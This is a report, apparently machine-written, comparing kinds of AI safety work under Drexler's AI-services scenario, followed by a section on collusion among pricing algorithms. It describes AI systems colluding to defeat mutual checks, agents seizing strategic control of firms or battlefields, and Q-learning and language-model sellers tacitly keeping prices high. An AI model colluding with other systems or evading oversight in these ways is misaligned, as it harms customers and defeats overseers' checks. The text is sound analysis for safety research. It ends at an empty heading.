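# Which AI Safety Work Matters Most if Risk Comes from Many AI Systems

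## The AI-services scenario and the kinds of safety work compared

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its early theory imagined a single superintelligent agent, far more capable than any person, that makes its own plans and acts on the world to reach a goal. Such an agent could reach almost any goal more easily if it stayed switched on and controlled more resources, so one with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. On this picture, it is fairly clear that researchers must get that one system's goals right, and that most other safety work comes second.

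Drexler (2019) described a different scenario in *Reframing Superintelligence*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford. He started from AI services that companies were already deploying, such as translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search. He expected these services to multiply and improve until together they could do almost anything, including build new services. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, which is also the abbreviation of the unrelated Center for AI Safety. This section calls it the AI-services scenario. It still includes agents, but as one class of product among many.

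If Drexler is right, danger may come from a pricing program, a tool for designing proteins, a coding assistant, or several such systems interacting. With no single source of danger, it is not obvious which safety work does the most good.

### Translation as a powerful but bounded service

Drexler's example is language translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and is then finished. To do this superbly, it would need broad knowledge, because people write about chemistry, history, psychology and engineering, and translators make mistakes when they don't understand the subject. A superintelligent translation system might therefore have more knowledge of the world than any human.

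Drexler claims that such broad knowledge need not make the system dangerous, because its task can stay narrow. If developers train it to translate well and use little computing time, training penalizes any computation that does not improve the translation. Planning to acquire more servers would use computing time without improving the next sentence, so training should eliminate it.

He also separates building a system from using it. The translation product does not need to contain the machinery for developing new AI. Developers can collect experience from many copies in use, as a maker of self-driving cars might learn from millions of miles of driving a day, and then release an improved version. Because each version stays fixed after release, they can test it thoroughly beforehand.

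This is an argument about what training rewards, and Drexler did not test it experimentally. He wrote it between late 2016 and late 2018, before chat assistants existed, and critics doubt that separate services could compete with more unified agents. Drexler himself accepted that people could use bounded services for bad purposes, and he thought the harder questions were about what people would choose to do with them.

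### The basic terms

An *AI service* is a system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes actions, usually with software tools, to reach a goal. An agent can also be a service, as when it books one train journey and stops, but an agent with a standing instruction to increase a company's profits is not, because its task has no natural stopping point.

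A *general model* is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind chat assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the report. Few organisations can afford that, so many businesses build their products on models that others trained.

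Seemingly separate AI services can share a source of risk, which complicates the scenario. A legal assistant and a hospital's record-keeping tool, for example, may run on the same general model. A flaw in that model is then a *shared cause*, a single fault that can do harm in many domains at once.

*Alignment* is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. But developers, users and the wider public may want different things, and this problem grows when AI systems interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between agents whose users have opposed interests. For example, two agents bargaining for different firms can each serve their own firm faithfully and still fail to reach a deal that both firms wanted.

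*Group behaviour* is what several interacting systems do together that tests of each one alone would not show. Hammond and colleagues sort its failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. Agents may fail to coordinate when they share a goal, or end up in conflict when their goals differ. They may also collude in a competitive market, where customers rely on the sellers not cooperating. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds two mechanisms that need no bad intent in any agent: an error in one agent can spread through the others connected to it, and private information can leak from one context into another.

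It is much less clear how common such failures are. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. They also noted that developers tested their systems in isolation, although the systems would soon be interacting. A lack of recorded failures under those conditions is weak evidence that the risk is low.

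*Resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can keep treating patients while its computers are down.

### Four kinds of work

*Domain-specific work* lowers risk in one field of use. For example, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funds the TRACTOR project, which aims to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, a newer language. Programs in C can easily read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors. Rust prevents most of them. The translated program is safer whether the attacker is a person, a state or an AI agent, and achieving this doesn't require understanding how any AI model works internally. However, the translation does not reduce risk in biology or financial markets.

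Some domain-specific work has a sharper edge. A tool that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them and the people who break in. Defence-first development is the attempt to manage this by deliberately advancing protective uses of a technology ahead of harmful ones. (The literature says "differential technology development".)

*Governance* means the laws, standards and institutions that determine what AI developers and users must do. One example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

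*Monitoring* means watching AI systems in use, singly or in groups, to detect harm and respond to it. A company might log the messages its purchasing agents exchange with suppliers' agents, and halt its agents when prices start to rise for no reason its staff can find. In practice, monitoring is hard to separate from governance. A duty to report incidents achieves little if nobody is watching for them, and operators who see something alarming may keep quiet unless a rule requires them to report it.

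Work on the *alignment of general models* changes the widely used model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings as a reward signal to train the model towards answers that people prefer. An improvement to the model may reach every product built on it, but may not survive when other companies adapt the model to their own purposes.

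Resilience is missing from this list because it is a goal that several kinds of work can serve. Rewriting vulnerable software makes a power grid more resilient, and so does a law requiring the grid's operator to keep a manual fallback.

### Five tests of value

A common way to compare such options comes from people who advise on careers and charity. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that one extra dollar does into three factors:

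good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first factor is *scale*, the size of the risk. The second is *solvability*, how much of the remaining problem would go away if spending doubled. The third is *neglectedness*, which depends on how much others are already doing. When the three factors are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar.

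Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same additional amount of the problem. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already being spent. If two problems were equal in scale and solvability, but one received $10 million a year and the other $1 billion, an extra dollar would do about a hundred times as much good on the first.

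Spending is harder to count than the formula suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The second figure measures spending on building AI, so a donor can't use it to judge whether resilience is more neglected than alignment. Banks and software firms also contribute indirectly to resilience when they repair security holes to avoid losing money to break-ins, whether or not anybody calls this AI safety. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability, reasoning that extra money achieves less where others have already tried the promising approaches.

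The comparison adds two more tests to these three. One is *carry-over*, meaning whether a result in one domain also helps in others. 80,000 Hours would ideally count such spillovers as part of scale. But when risk is spread over many fields, carry-over is much of the difference between fixing a general model and fixing one industry's software, so it deserves a separate test. Scale must then cover only the domain where the work takes place, or the same benefit is counted twice.

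The other is *timing*, because a safeguard that arrives after the harm is worth little. The time available is uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A research programme that needs eight years may be very valuable if progress slows down but close to useless if it accelerates dramatically. Hurrying is also risky, because rules written before the evidence is available may be ineffective or harmful.

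80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, "screening DNA orders" will tend to score better than "AI governance" simply because someone has already picked a good project out of the larger field, so a fair comparison has to be between two specific projects.

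### How one test can reverse the ranking

Suppose AI is used in ten fields, and each faces 10 units of expected harm over the next decade, for a total of 100. Two projects cost the same. The first is a screening tool for one field, which works immediately and removes 30% of the harm there, or 3 units. The second improves the training of a general model used in all ten fields, and removes 5% of the harm in each field where the improvement holds.

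If it holds everywhere, the second project removes 5 units, more than the first project's 3. If it holds only in the field where the developers tested it, the second project removes half a unit, a sixth of what the first removes. If it holds everywhere but the project takes so long that half of the decade's harm has already happened, the second project removes 2.5 units, slightly less than the first. And if a company was about to build the same screening tool anyway, most of the first project's 3 units would have been removed without it, so the second project may again make the larger difference.

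The figures are invented, and because they are fixed, they leave out uncertainty, which would require a model with probabilities. They do illustrate how two experts may agree on every estimate of danger and still rank the projects differently, because only one of them expects improvements to general models to carry over.

### Why these seven cases

The cases differ in what kind of system causes the trouble and who can respond. Competing pricing algorithms are specialised systems, so they show group behaviour in a fairly simple form. Screening DNA orders for AI-designed proteins also concerns specialised tools, but the main worry there is deliberate misuse, and the companies that make the DNA provide the defence. Work on software flaws involves general models, which can help both attackers and defenders.

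The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, involved a large group of OpenAI's test agents. It is the only incident among the seven, and it can be used to check ideas about groups of agents that had rested largely on theory and simulation. The EU AI Act regulates both particular uses of AI and general models, so the two approaches can be compared within a single law.

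The remaining two cases, Drexler's report and Google DeepMind's plan for markets of AI agents, are proposals. A proposal is weaker evidence than an incident or a working safeguard because it shows what someone expects to succeed. This report includes them because they address the whole problem of many interacting systems, which work inside a single field rarely does. Drexler's comes first because the other six cases test his description of a world that mostly didn't exist when he wrote it.

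## Drexler's 2019 report and the research it recommends

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, starting an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on AI risk usually assumed that an agent would do this by rewriting itself repeatedly until nobody could control it. Drexler accepted that AI might speed up its own development, perhaps very quickly, but he thought ordinary research tools could do this without a self-rewriting agent. This changes which safety research looks most useful.

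### From automated research to general capability

Drexler starts by arguing that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate every kind of human task, including those that make up AI research. By 2017, researchers were already using programs to search for better neural network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide what the programs searched through.

AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and improving training methods. None of them requires a system that can do everything, so a company can give each one to a separate tool. Progress accelerates as the tools help to build better tools, but no tool has to modify itself.

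When a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the same tools can design, train and test a new one that can. Drexler therefore considers the collection of services as general as any single agent.

A self-modifying agent would have to become good at developing AI before it became good at anything more threatening, because it would acquire its other abilities that way. Developers who had a system at that stage could use it as a development tool and test each product before release. If they instead built the same ability into an agent with its own goals, they could no longer inspect the intermediate steps, and their customers would gain no new services.

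Drexler still expected somebody to build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, because many people want to create one for its own sake. Advanced services would make the job easier.

Keeping services separate also gives developers more ways to control them. They can limit what information a service receives and whether it remembers earlier tasks, and they can have services check each other's answers. These checks only work if the services don't collude. Drexler argues that collusion is difficult when there are many systems with different training and opposed objectives, and when they make one-off decisions with little information about the wider situation. If a deception needs every system to take part, one reliable critic is enough to expose it. However, critics adapted from the same general model may all overlook the same error, and adding more of them would then achieve little.

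### The risks that remain

Drexler devoted a chapter to what could still go wrong. Advanced services could help someone build a dangerous agent, or let criminals and other bad actors do things they couldn't do before. Services could also cause harm without any bad intent, because one that is useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or security. Both people may have legitimate interests, so better software won't resolve the conflict.

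He also worried about harmful services that people enjoy. Companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to choose appealing messages, whether or not they were true. Monitoring may miss such harm because satisfied users have little reason to complain.

Services can also start to behave like an agent when people connect them. Suppose a shop uses one service to write advertisements, another to set prices, and another to move the budget towards whatever earned the most last week. Each performs a bounded task, but the combined system pursues revenue week after week and adapts to obstacles, even though nobody designed it as an agent. Drexler wanted more research on when this happens. He thought the problem was especially difficult when people deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

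### Why conventional risks become more urgent

Drexler used "conventional risks" to mean unpredictable failures, manipulation of AI systems by attackers, crime, destabilising military uses and economic disruption. He thought a scenario without a runaway superintelligence leaves less time to deal with these. If AI automates AI research, new abilities may arrive surprisingly fast and bring the familiar harms with them, perhaps in more acute forms. He considered extreme risks relatively avoidable, although they too could appear sooner than people expected.

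This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's argument that developers would learn from small failures before large ones became possible, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Aircraft designers had years to study each crash. If a new generation of AI follows every few months, developers may not understand why a system failed until its successor is in use, and legislators and police forces will need longer still. The test of timing therefore favours safeguards that people can prepare before they know which service will cause trouble.

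### What Drexler would fund

One of Drexler's main proposals is a predictive model of human approval, an AI system that takes a description of an action and estimates how people would react to it. Developers could train it on news, novels, court records, advice columns and films, which contain a huge number of examples of people judging what others do. They could then invite the public to fool the model with difficult cases, and train it further on its mistakes. A service that plans railways, for example, could submit each draft to the model and flag the ones people would probably reject. The model would not act in the world itself, so developers could test it separately.

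This work carries over well, because one approval model could check services in many fields. But the model's errors would affect all those services, giving their failures a shared cause. Drexler thought the approval criteria might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on society, where people disagree about what is acceptable.

Drexler also wanted research on capabilities that help detect potential bad actors, though he described these in less detail. This is defence-first development, and it has the usual problem that people can also use a tool for finding terrorists to find dissidents. Its value depends partly on who operates it and under what laws.

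An easier proposal was to write safety guidelines that codify existing good practices. Developers already tried many designs before relying on one, tested systems for particular tasks, and built large systems from separate modules. Such guidelines would place little burden on anyone, and Drexler hoped that agreeing on them would get developers and safety researchers used to working together before harder questions arose. He assumed that the AI of the time posed no catastrophic risk. The guidelines would do little by themselves if competition later made these practices harder to keep up.

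Drexler recommended two kinds of research on behaviour that arises between services. Engineers would study how to design combinations of services that stay stable and transparent, while theorists would study what goal-directed agents do, so that engineers know which patterns to look for. Older research on superintelligent agents can still help identify how to give an agent a bounded task and which combinations of design and task become dangerous. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) described this as a main role for technical safety researchers in Drexler's scenario. Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler several times, added that Drexler wanted researchers to keep adjusting AI services as they developed, rather than treat safety as a problem to solve once.

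The most ambitious proposal is a system of AI-based security services. AI systems would first compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers. Before dangerous agents existed, governments or other institutions would deploy the successful defences with far more resources than any likely attacker had. Surveillance would establish the most that any untrusted person or system could physically do, and the defenders would step in when that became threatening. Drexler noted that some operating systems already had mathematically proven security guarantees.

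Such defences would work whatever the attacker's goals were, so nobody would have to align every agent in the world. But the plan requires extensive surveillance, and Drexler acknowledged that it raised questions about law and political order that he could not answer. It also requires time to prepare, and critics questioned where that time would come from.

### Lee's four research areas

Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, drew up a more technical list. Writing for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, she argued that developers should deliberately follow Drexler's model because it would make AI easier to check. She recommended work in four areas:

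- **Testing by simulation.** Developers of an office-cleaning robot could put it in a virtual office, create unusual situations and reset the simulation after each one. They could then test it in a real room with volunteers and a quick way to stop it.
- **Interpretability.** This means making it possible to understand what a system does and why. Even if each service is opaque, engineers can read what the services send each other. They could also train services to predict the behaviour of others. For example, if journeys take longer than a route planner estimates, the growing gap may show that the planner needs retraining.
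- **Monitoring.** Operators would look for patterns in the services' failures and decide when to stop and retrain them.
- **Hierarchical reinforcement learning.** In this method, one system breaks a large task into parts, passes them to subordinate systems and rewards each for completing its part. The subordinates may divide their tasks further.

Lee is right that narrow services have some advantages. Mistakes are easier to define when a system has one task. Engineers can trace a fault to a particular service and shut that service down without stopping everything else. They can also set trip wires, which are weaknesses deliberately left in a system. A system with the right objective would not exploit them, so exploiting one triggers an alarm.

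A whole collection of services may not be easy to check. Ten services can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting larger groups or the order in which the services act. Testing each service separately reveals little about these combinations. The result of a narrow task can also be hard to verify. If a service only proposes new drugs, a laboratory may still need months to find out whether a proposal is safe.

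Much of Lee's argument depends on two assumptions. One is that models stay fixed after release. She reasons that an error in training one model will then not compromise the models that use its output. The error won't affect their training, but it can still make their results wrong. A route planner with a wrong map will send the wrong route to a booking service every time, even if neither model changes.

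The other assumption is that services do not automatically feed their outputs into each other, which gives people a chance to check them. But customers often want automation because it removes such pauses. Hierarchical reinforcement learning would also remove them, since the planning system directs its subordinates without waiting for a person. Lee makes this work conditional on progress in the other three areas, especially simulation. If developers build the hierarchies first, they lose much of what was supposed to make services easier to check.

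Lee also expected AI built from services to improve at a slow to medium pace, because people would still drive most of the development. That would give engineers time to notice unexpected behaviour and governments time to agree on standards. But this doesn't follow from Drexler's report, which doesn't promise such a pace and allows AI research to accelerate without any obvious limit.

### Whether tasks can be divided

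Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system, but he doubted that they would remain competitive once one existed. He argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. To write about Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which came from conversations, essays and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

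Ngo thought that letting an AI system learn its own internal divisions would usually work better than having people design them. Systems trained end to end, from raw input to final result, were already outperforming systems that engineers had built in stages. But perhaps nobody will understand what the learned parts do. If every such part counts as a service, so does each lobe of the human brain, and we can't infer anything about a system's safety from the fact that it is made of services. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly.

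Drexler replies that a single agent only appears simpler. It would need all the functions that the services provide and a way to coordinate them, and combining everything in one system merely hides the complexity. He adds that people do their most impressive work through organisations with specialised members, and that developers can train a component end to end while giving it a bounded task.

This shows that a general agent must be complicated inside, but developers may not need to understand that complexity to produce one, because training could produce it. The dispute is therefore largely about how well modular systems perform compared with integrated ones.

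The same question arises for the overseer, the system that combines the services. Ngo suggested that an overseer would need broad knowledge, planning skill and enough time to carry out long projects, and so might use the services it controls to pursue its goals. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which would help only if such an overseer performed nearly as well as a unified one. Lee compares the overseer to a search engine that finds the right service for each request. Such a system sounds harmless when the request is for a translation, but running a factory for a year would require it to do much more than find the right service.

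### Agents that make money or win wars

Even if services can do all useful work, somebody may still profit from an agent. Much of the economy rewards people for capturing wealth as well as for creating it, and the owner of an agent that earns money without supervision may not care whether it helps anyone else. Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value is therefore more convincing for society as a whole than for an individual who wants to make money.

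Ngo described how a company might gradually replace its chief executive with AI systems. Once the executive can no longer improve on one system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then connect the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

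In his report, Drexler distinguished between tactical and strategic decisions. A trading program or a missile defence may have to react before a person can, so competition favours giving it control. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also present excellent options, and Drexler expected senior people to keep the choice for themselves. That may well hold for presidents and chief executives, who want to keep their authority. It is less likely to hold for someone who is content to let an AI run a trading account unsupervised.

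Military rivalry makes the distinction harder to maintain. If one side automates slightly more of its decisions and reacts faster, the other has a reason to follow, and the process may end with one system that monitors the whole battlefield and directs everything. Armed forces have reasons to resist this, since they test weapons before accepting them, and a weapon that later modifies itself is no longer the one they tested. They may also prefer many cheap drones to one highly capable machine. But a unified system can direct many drones without modifying itself, so these reasons weigh more against self-modification than against central control.

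### Which services arrive first

Drexler's security plan depends on what he called unopposed preparation, in which people use highly capable AI services to build defences during a period before dangerous general agents exist. But as soon as those services became available, they could also help somebody build such an agent. If that person expected to gain power by acting before the defences were ready, the plan itself would give them a reason to hurry.

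Drexler expected a delay mainly because he thought services could grow out of existing research, while general agents still needed conceptual breakthroughs. This technological forecast does not cover harmful uses of services that require no general agent, such as attacks that use a tool for finding software flaws. One criminal can use such a tool on the day it appears, but thousands of organisations may need to install a defence, and some of them will wait.

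The order will probably differ between fields, and it depends partly on what people decide to fund. To predict it, researchers would have to work out which other services each dangerous or protective service requires, and which of those need new scientific ideas, more computing power or only more data. They would also have to estimate how long a defence takes to spread once invented. This is difficult to do years in advance, but within a particular field researchers can often check whether a known attack already has a defence and how many organisations have installed it.

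### Whether agent research should still come first

Ngo argued that Drexler's scenario could be accurate without changing what researchers should do. If services are much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, a small improvement in the safety of agents may reduce the total risk more than nearly eliminating the danger from services. In Ngo's example, reducing a 50% risk by 10% lowers the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by 90% lowers it by only 4.5 points.

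Ngo was less confident of this than of his other arguments, and the percentages were only an illustration. The comparison leaves out cost, so if the 90% reduction cost a tenth as much as the 10% reduction, money spent on services would achieve much more. Ngo allowed for this by making an exception if research on services proved considerably more tractable. He compared only existential catastrophes. Someone who also counts fraud, unemployment and ordinary cyberattacks will give more weight to services, because those harms can occur before anyone builds a general agent.

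His argument assumes that unified agents will eventually arrive and overtake collections of services. He expected them to have a more efficient internal structure and did not trust governments to coordinate well enough to prevent them. Drexler answered that a well-prepared world could restrain such agents even if their goals were wrong. Both positions therefore depend on how much preparation there will be, which is uncertain.

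### What Drexler conceded in 2023

In 2023, after chat assistants had come into wide use, Drexler reviewed his report chapter by chapter. He thought his general picture was still right, because companies were mostly using AI to provide bounded services. But large language models, the general models behind these assistants, were very different from anything he had anticipated.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology, the language model, was providing many services. He concluded that general abilities can support narrow roles, but admitted that language models also showed how broad abilities could fit into a single system. He thought this weakened his argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he still expected people to build them.

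Language models also complicated Drexler's view of goals. A model need not have a lasting goal of its own, but some prompts can make it play an agent that does, and even propose plans for conquering the world. The limits a developer sets for one use may therefore disappear when someone else writes the prompt.

Some developments supported Drexler's views. Language models had learned much about what people approve of, largely as he had proposed. They had also acquired broad knowledge from text with relatively little trial and error in real or simulated environments, and he considered this way of learning less hazardous. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than groups of task-focused systems. He expected the dominant threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

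### How the research list changes

The biggest change since 2019 is the discovery that one general technology can supply many services. This makes aligning general models more valuable than it appeared then, and it makes Drexler's checks between services less dependable. He pointed out in 2023 that developers can use training and prompting to make copies of a model differ, but the copies may still share mistakes. Researchers would have to measure how often a critic and the system it checks fail on the same cases.

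Language models now partly fill the role of approval models, so research should focus more on where their judgements fail and whether other systems act on those judgements than on building new approval models. A model may correctly predict that people would object to an action and still carry it out if its training or instructions lead it to.

If general agents are easier to build than Drexler thought in 2019, the period of unopposed preparation may be short or may not exist. That weakens the case for security services that only a superintelligent AI could design, and strengthens the case for defences that people can install with existing tools. It also strengthens Ngo's argument for studying agents directly. Guidelines based on current practice need revision too. They rested on the assumption that current systems posed no catastrophic risk, but Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models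 had made the risks on his list more concrete and urgent.

Drexler's concessions do not weaken the case for detecting bad actors, and his expectation that human misuse will dominate strengthens it. Studying group behaviour also remains important, because the shop in the earlier example can end up with a system that relentlessly pursues revenue whether its three services are specialised programs or copies of one language model.

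## Prices set by competing algorithms

When one shop uses a program to set its prices, its competitors often do the same. Each program's only task is to find the price that earns its owner the most. Each may do this well, but customers may pay much more than they would if the shops competed. The harm comes from the programs' combined behaviour rather than from any single program.

By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 popular items on Amazon had automated their prices, according to a finding cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Calvano and colleagues studied whether such programs could learn to collude, that is, to keep prices high together instead of undercutting each other. Competition law forbids sellers to agree on this. It mostly tolerates *tacit* collusion, in which sellers never communicate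 but each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. One reason is that people seem to find tacit collusion extremely difficult.

### Two sellers in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues simulated a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each product costs 1 to make. In every period, the sellers simultaneously choose their prices from 15 options between 1.43 and 1.97, and each customer buys one of the products or nothing. If each seller chose the best reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.925.

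The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last period, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that this choice will bring from then on. After each period the program corrects one cell:

new estimate = 85% of old estimate + 15% of (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new row)

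The factor 0.95 makes future profit count slightly less than present profit. At first the programs choose prices at random, and over time they rely increasingly on the table. Nobody tells them how customers behave or that cooperation might raise profits, and they can't send each other messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a *profit gain*:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

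The profit gain is 0 when the sellers compete fully and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. With 1,000 potential customers, the paper's demand formula gives each seller a profit of 223 at the competitive price and 337.5 at the monopoly price. At a price of 1.78, a common result in the simulations, each earns 323, so the profit gain is 100 / 114.5, or about 87%. About 115 fewer customers buy anything than at the competitive price, and the rest pay a fifth more. The price has moved only 68% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This percentage is lower than the profit gain because profits change little near the monopoly price, so studies that measure prices report lower figures for the same behaviour.

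Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, and the average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. In their main setting, the average gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

### What happens after a price cut

At 1.78, a seller could earn about 10% more for one period by cutting its price to around 1.61. To see why neither did, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy. The other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. The initial cut lowered that seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

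Calvano and colleagues also removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a price cut. In another test, they gave future profits much less weight in the programs' decisions, so that later punishment hardly mattered. The profit gain fell to modest levels in both cases, and to 16% in one of the settings that gave future profits less weight. They concluded that the high prices depended on the threat of punishment and did not result just from a failure to learn.

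### Whether the programs really punish each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same price wars. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other program cut its own price in 960 of the pairs. Epivent and Lambin had reported this response earlier. A human cartel would be unlikely to punish a member for charging more. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so we can learn little from their return to those prices after a price cut.

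Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy, allowing the reply to be a series of prices instead of a single cut. This reply would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. They concluded that the programs keep prices high because neither has learned that undercutting would be more profitable.

Calvano and colleagues had some evidence against this reading. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if they were simply drifting back to their earlier prices. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have done better against the other along the path they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but they trained most of their pairs differently, for a fixed two million steps with regular resets, and used only five pairs trained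 under the original rules as a check. It is therefore unclear how often programs learn strategies that really deter undercutting.

Customers pay the same high price either way, but the reason for it affects what would bring it down. If the programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable, a more capable competitor may lower the price without a regulator's help. But if the threat of punishment for undercutting is real, that competitor will have good reason to keep its price high too.

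Critics also doubt that the coordination would survive a change of competitor. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and paired programs from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, which left learning on, the profit gain first dropped from 85% to about 20%. But the new pairs stabilized in less than a tenth of the original training time, with profits only somewhat lower than before. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews many such duopoly studies and finds that some show collusion while others show it to be fragile. Its own results suggest that collusion can increase when one seller has better pricing technology.

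### How quickly programs learn

In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) still calls this kind of learning impractical in a real market. It also calls the strategy its own Q-learning program learned very simple: cooperate, punish a price cut for one period, and then cooperate again. A firm could write that rule by hand instead of having a program learn it.

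In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer method, soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, so updating its estimate for one price also changes its estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning corrects one cell at a time. High prices emerged within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable.

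This was faster, but the collusion was weaker. The average profit gain was about 30%, below Frick's benchmark of 40% for sellers who choose prices at random. Another method he tried reached more than 80% in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly price changes, by charging high prices whatever the other seller did. Any competitor could exploit such a program, but customers would overpay until one did.

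### German petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it or when, so they looked in each station's price record for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in features that indicate algorithmic pricing. Most breaks came around the time the software spread.

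Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station's operator might adopt it when they already expect better business. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them.

An earlier working paper by Assad gives these changes in margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs:

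| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, no local competitor | No increase |
| All markets with competitors | Up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins rose only where competing stations both used the software. If it had simply been better at judging what customers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitors hadn't adopted it. According to Frick, the increase took a couple of years, about as long as human petrol sellers in another study took to learn to coordinate.

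The study by Assad and colleagues is the best evidence that the effect exists outside simulations, but it does not show how the programs produced the effect. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, and they could not inspect the software itself. The programs at two neighbouring stations may have learned to avoid price wars, or the stations may have bought similar products from the same supplier.

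### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which general-purpose language models set prices in a simulated duopoly. Each seller's model received written instructions and a record of past prices and profits, then chose the next price. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

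Such models already have broad knowledge of business and don't need a million rounds of trial and error, which weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. A regulator who read their instructions might find only a request to maximise long-run profit. Many sellers may also rent the same general model, in which case its tendencies would influence all their prices.

Later experiments have found other ways for language models to coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms that sold several products and divided the market by each specialising in some of them, without communicating directly. It also cites work by Affonso on shopping agents, which choose products for customers. Platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the agents' biases, and their strategies reinforced one another, so customers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.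 These are all simulations, and no field study comparable to the German one has measured the effect of language models on prices.

### RealPage and the sharing of rivals' data

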